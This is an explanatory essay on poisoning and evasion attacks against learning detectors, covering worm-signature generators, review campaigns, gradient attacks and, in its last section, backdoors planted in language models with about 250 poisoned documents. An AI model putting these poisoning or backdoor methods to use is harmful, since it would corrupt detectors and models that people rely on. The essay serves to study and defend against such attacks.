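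Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph*, attacked it with samples that were all correctly labelled, as Nelson and colleagues later did with SpamBayes. A worm must contain certain bytes to exploit a flaw in its target, but its author can choose much of the rest. Polygraph's simplest method took every string that occurred in all the captured samples, and blocked traffic only if it contained all of those strings. The attack exploits this as follows:

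1. The author puts 400 meaningless markers in every copy of the worm, and Polygraph includes them in the signature.
2. Once the signature is in use, the worm drops one marker. New copies no longer match.
3. Polygraph captures a new copy and removes that marker from the signature.
4. The worm drops another marker, and so on until none are left.

Newsome and colleagues simulated a million vulnerable computers and a defender who monitored 1,000 internet addresses. The worm at first infected about 1,000 computers for every sample the defender captured. Without the markers, Polygraph needed five samples to produce a correct signature, by which time the worm had infected 4,990 computers, or 0.5%. With them, Polygraph needed 400 samples, and the worm had infected 330,000 computers by then. The simulation assumed that new signatures reached everyone instantly, so a real defender would have done worse.

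The worm has to find out when a new signature comes into use, but a variation works without any feedback. Each copy includes each of α markers with probability p. After s samples, the expected share of new copies that the signature misses is

F = 1 − p^(αpˢ)

The exponent αpˢ is the number of markers expected to appear in all s samples by chance. With 400 markers and p = 0.995, about 242 appear in all of the first 100 samples. A new copy has a 30% chance of containing all 242, so the signature misses 70% of the worm's copies.

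Polygraph's naive Bayes method withstood both versions because its threshold was set by how much legitimate traffic it would block, and the meaningless markers did not occur in legitimate traffic. Newsome and colleagues defeated it with strings that tend to occur together in a small share of legitimate requests. Some legitimate traffic then scored higher than the worm, so the method had to block that traffic or miss the worm completely. Newsome and colleagues suggested that a spammer could do the same with phrases from job offers. A filter trained on such spam might block real offers, and a careful user might hesitate to mark the messages as spam. They did not test this on a spam filter.

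The other group used false examples. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, by Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, describes a worm that sent a harmless decoy along with each real attack, so that the signature generator collected both as suspicious. Polygraph's developers had said that it could cope when 80% of its suspicious traffic was ordinary noise. But with one decoy per attack, or 50% noise, Polygraph produced no useful signature in 20% or 44% of trials, depending on the text in the decoys. With two decoys per attack, the figures rose to 85% and 62%.

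Some decoys contained overlapping pieces of the browser name "Firefox/0.10.1", which appeared in about 12% of legitimate requests. Naive Bayes treated each piece as separate evidence, as Graham's filter had done with "sex" and "sexy". In one test, Naive Bayes could either block 11.74% of harmless traffic or miss every copy of the worm.

All of this took place in simulations and laboratories. Automatic signature generators were not widely used, so worm writers had no reason to attack them. There is less evidence of poisoning against working malware detectors. Biggio and Roli mention an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab submitted misleading samples to a shared database to make rivals' products block harmless files. Kaspersky denied the accusation. The spammers' false votes at Gmail are still better evidence of deliberate poisoning in practice.

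### One-star ratings as false reports

User ratings are also labels, and they have been attacked openly outside email. The 4chan campaign against CNN's mobile app began on 5 July 2017, when one user called for one-star reviews. Digiday's *CNN’s mobile app is under siege from Trump supporters* reported that more than 2,000 such reviews arrived within nine hours. Five days later, CNN released an update that reset the app's rating in Apple's store. Campaigners noticed, and over 95% of the new version's reviews also gave it one star.

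Wyrich, in *CNN apps on Android, Apple hit with flood of one-star reviews*, found that the Android app still averaged 3.8 stars when the current Apple version was already being overwhelmed. Apple's store showed ratings for the current version separately, so the campaign had far fewer old reviews to outweigh. For example, adding 2,000 one-star ratings to 50,000 ratings that average 4 stars lowers the average only to 3.88, but adding them to 100 ratings with the same average lowers it to 1.14. Resetting the count for a new version therefore removed the false reviews but made the next attack easier.

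Nobody established how much harm the campaign did, and Marketing Dive said it was unclear whether the ratings had deterred anyone from downloading the app. A similar effort against Donald Trump's campaign app in 2020 partly backfired. Fortune's *TikTok teens target the Trump campaign again* (2020) counted more than 103,000 one-star reviews, but people had to download the app to review it, and the downloads raised its store ranking.

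Unlike in vote gaming, many of the reviewers in these campaigns were probably real people giving an opinion, even if it had little to do with the app, so a search for bots would find little to remove. Google worked with CNN's developers to identify spammy reviews, but accusing an app of spreading fake news did not break the store's rules. Facebook dealt with false reports by rating the users who filed them and limiting how often each could report. Those measures would have worked poorly against thousands of strangers who each left a single review.

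### Speed and costly features at Facebook

Stein and colleagues described the contest with attackers as a four-stage cycle. An attack starts and runs undetected, Facebook notices it and prepares a response, the response blocks it, and the attackers eventually notice and change their method. The attackers profit during the first two stages, so Facebook tried to shorten those and lengthen the last two.

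Facebook's example resembles the history of spam. Phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines, and Facebook filtered them by their text. The phishers then disguised their messages with punctuation, HTML tags and images. Facebook responded by using spam reports, internet addresses and the disguises as evidence, which forced the phishers to send through botnets and proxy servers.

Speed mattered more than accuracy in this setting, because each stolen account gave the attacker a new set of friends to deceive. Stein and colleagues preferred a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affected 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it would affect 100,000. This supports the prediction about fast retraining, but the attack on Polygraph shows that speed isn't always enough. Polygraph updated instantly in the simulation, yet every update removed only a marker that the worm had already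 abandoned. Fast retraining helps when the detector learns something the attacker still needs. Some learning detectors are also slow to update. Ashkenazy pointed out that retraining and checking Cylance's model would take much more work than sending customers a new virus signature.

For the same reason, Facebook favoured features that were harder for attackers to change, such as internet addresses over text. But malware on a user's own computer sends from the user's normal address, so the address doesn't help to detect it. The Koobface malware also got past the picture puzzles that Facebook used to stop automated activity, by showing them to the computer's owner and threatening to shut the machine down if they did not solve them. An attacker who cannot fake a feature may still be able to use a real user's, as spammers did by stealing established email accounts.

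Facebook later relied more on connections between accounts. An attacker can write any profile, but has little control over the friends of an account's friends. *Deep Entity Classification* reported Facebook's own estimate that a system using such features reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27% beyond what other methods achieved. Many fake accounts had survived the company's earlier defences. According to *Friend or Faux* (2020), Facebook disabled more than 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019, most of them within minutes of their creation, but those it missed still made up about 5% of its monthly users that year.

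### Where email is a poor guide

A spammer can rewrite a whole message as long as people can still understand and respond to it. A malware author has less freedom because the file must still work. Deleting or altering an instruction may break it, so the author mostly adds material. A detector can counter this by running the file in isolation and observing what it does. Biggio and Roli note that adding code that never runs has no effect on a detector that examines only behaviour. Rendering an email before filtering it applies the same idea, but a program's behaviour usually reveals more about its purpose than a message's appearance does. Newsome and colleagues recommended this approach for worms too, since a system that observes a successful attack can identify which bytes were necessary for it.

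Payment fraud differs from spam mainly in its labels. A reader recognizes most spam at a glance, but a cardholder may not dispute a payment until the next statement arrives. If thieves use a method for ten days and disputes take 30 days on average, the bank will have few confirmed examples until the thieves have moved on. In the 2006 TREC tests, delaying the labels by several days tripled the best filter's ranking error on one collection. A bank also learns little from the payments it refuses. Email users can rescue a message from the spam folder, but a refused payment never goes through, so the bank may not find out whether it was honest.

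Many of the best defences against spam depend on its volume. Providers compare thousands of copies and count reports, and security companies run honeypots, deliberately vulnerable systems that attract new attacks for study. These methods work poorly against malware written for a single company, which may never reach a honeypot or a second victim. Targeted email fraud poses the same problem, but a detector that mainly faces targeted attacks cannot rely on mass campaigns for most of its training data.

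### What image research rediscovered and added

The early attacks on spam filters targeted linear classifiers. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear ones, in which the effect of a feature depends on the others, would be safer. As Biggio and Roli recount, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in 2013 and found that their most aggressive attack succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the detector's nonlinearity was protecting it.

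Biggio, Roli and others showed the same year that it was not. The earlier attack had been suited to linear classifiers. The new one used the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score f changes with each feature of a particular item x:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂, … ∂f/∂xₙ)

The attacker calculates the gradient of the detector's score, changes the features in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and repeats. For a linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights, so choosing the best good words is a special case of this method. An attacker who doesn't know the detector can train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and try the result on the original. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

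Image recognition researchers developed similar methods while studying a different problem. Christian Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what neural networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its classification. They expected to have to change the object or background visibly, but the changes were almost imperceptible. This result, published in 2014, drew far more researchers to the subject than spam had. Biggio and Roli list several ideas that image researchers then rediscovered independently, including substitute models and attacks in repeated small steps. They also consider training on simulated attacks, now a standard defence for neural networks, to be similar to what Dalvi and colleagues did in 2004.

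Biggio and Roli helped develop the earlier work, so they have some interest in its getting credit, but the dates support their account. It also suggests that spam research influenced the later field less directly than the similarities between the two might imply. Many of those similarities arose because separate groups encountered the same problem.

Image research added the finding that a classifier could fail on an input that a person could hardly distinguish from the original. This revealed a flaw in what the network had learned as well as a security risk. But the emphasis on tiny changes can mislead people who design detectors, because a spammer or malware author cares only whether the item still works and gets through. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend testing detectors against attackers who make the largest change that their purpose allows, and measuring how accuracy falls as that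 limit rises.

### A share of the training data or a fixed number of documents

Nelson and colleagues made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of ham by controlling about 1% of its training mail. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports its result for language models as a number of documents rather than a share of the training data. Its experiments trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. In each case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. They worked about equally well on all the models, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

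Whether a larger training set is harder to poison depends on whether the attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. An attacker who needs 1% of the data needs 100 messages out of 10,000 but 10 million documents out of a billion, so size protects the model. Size gives no protection if 250 documents are enough however large the training set is. Assuming 1,000 tokens per document, 250 documents are about 0.004% of the smallest training set in the experiments and 0.0001% of the largest.

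The two results do not contradict each other, because the attacks had different aims. The SpamBayes attack had to overturn what the filter had already learned about ordinary words, so the more clean mail the filter had learned from, the more attack messages it took. But a made-up word that occurs nowhere else has no history to overcome. With the usual settings, its SpamBayes score after N spams is

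f = (N + 0.5) / (N + 1)

This formula does not include the size of the mailbox, so ten spams raise the score to 0.95 whether the filter has learned from 10,000 messages or 10 million. A backdoor with a rare trigger may work similarly, by teaching the model about inputs on which it has almost no other evidence. This is only an analogy, because language models learn very differently from SpamBayes. The experiments also stopped at 13 billion parameters, well short of the largest models.

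The difference also affects defences that cap each source's share of the training data. A cap of 0.1% would allow an attacker ten messages in a mailbox of 10,000, but a million documents in a collection of a billion, 4,000 times as many as the experiments needed. The risk extends to detectors as companies begin to use language models to sort security alerts. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) showed that poisoning could make such a model misclassify alerts.
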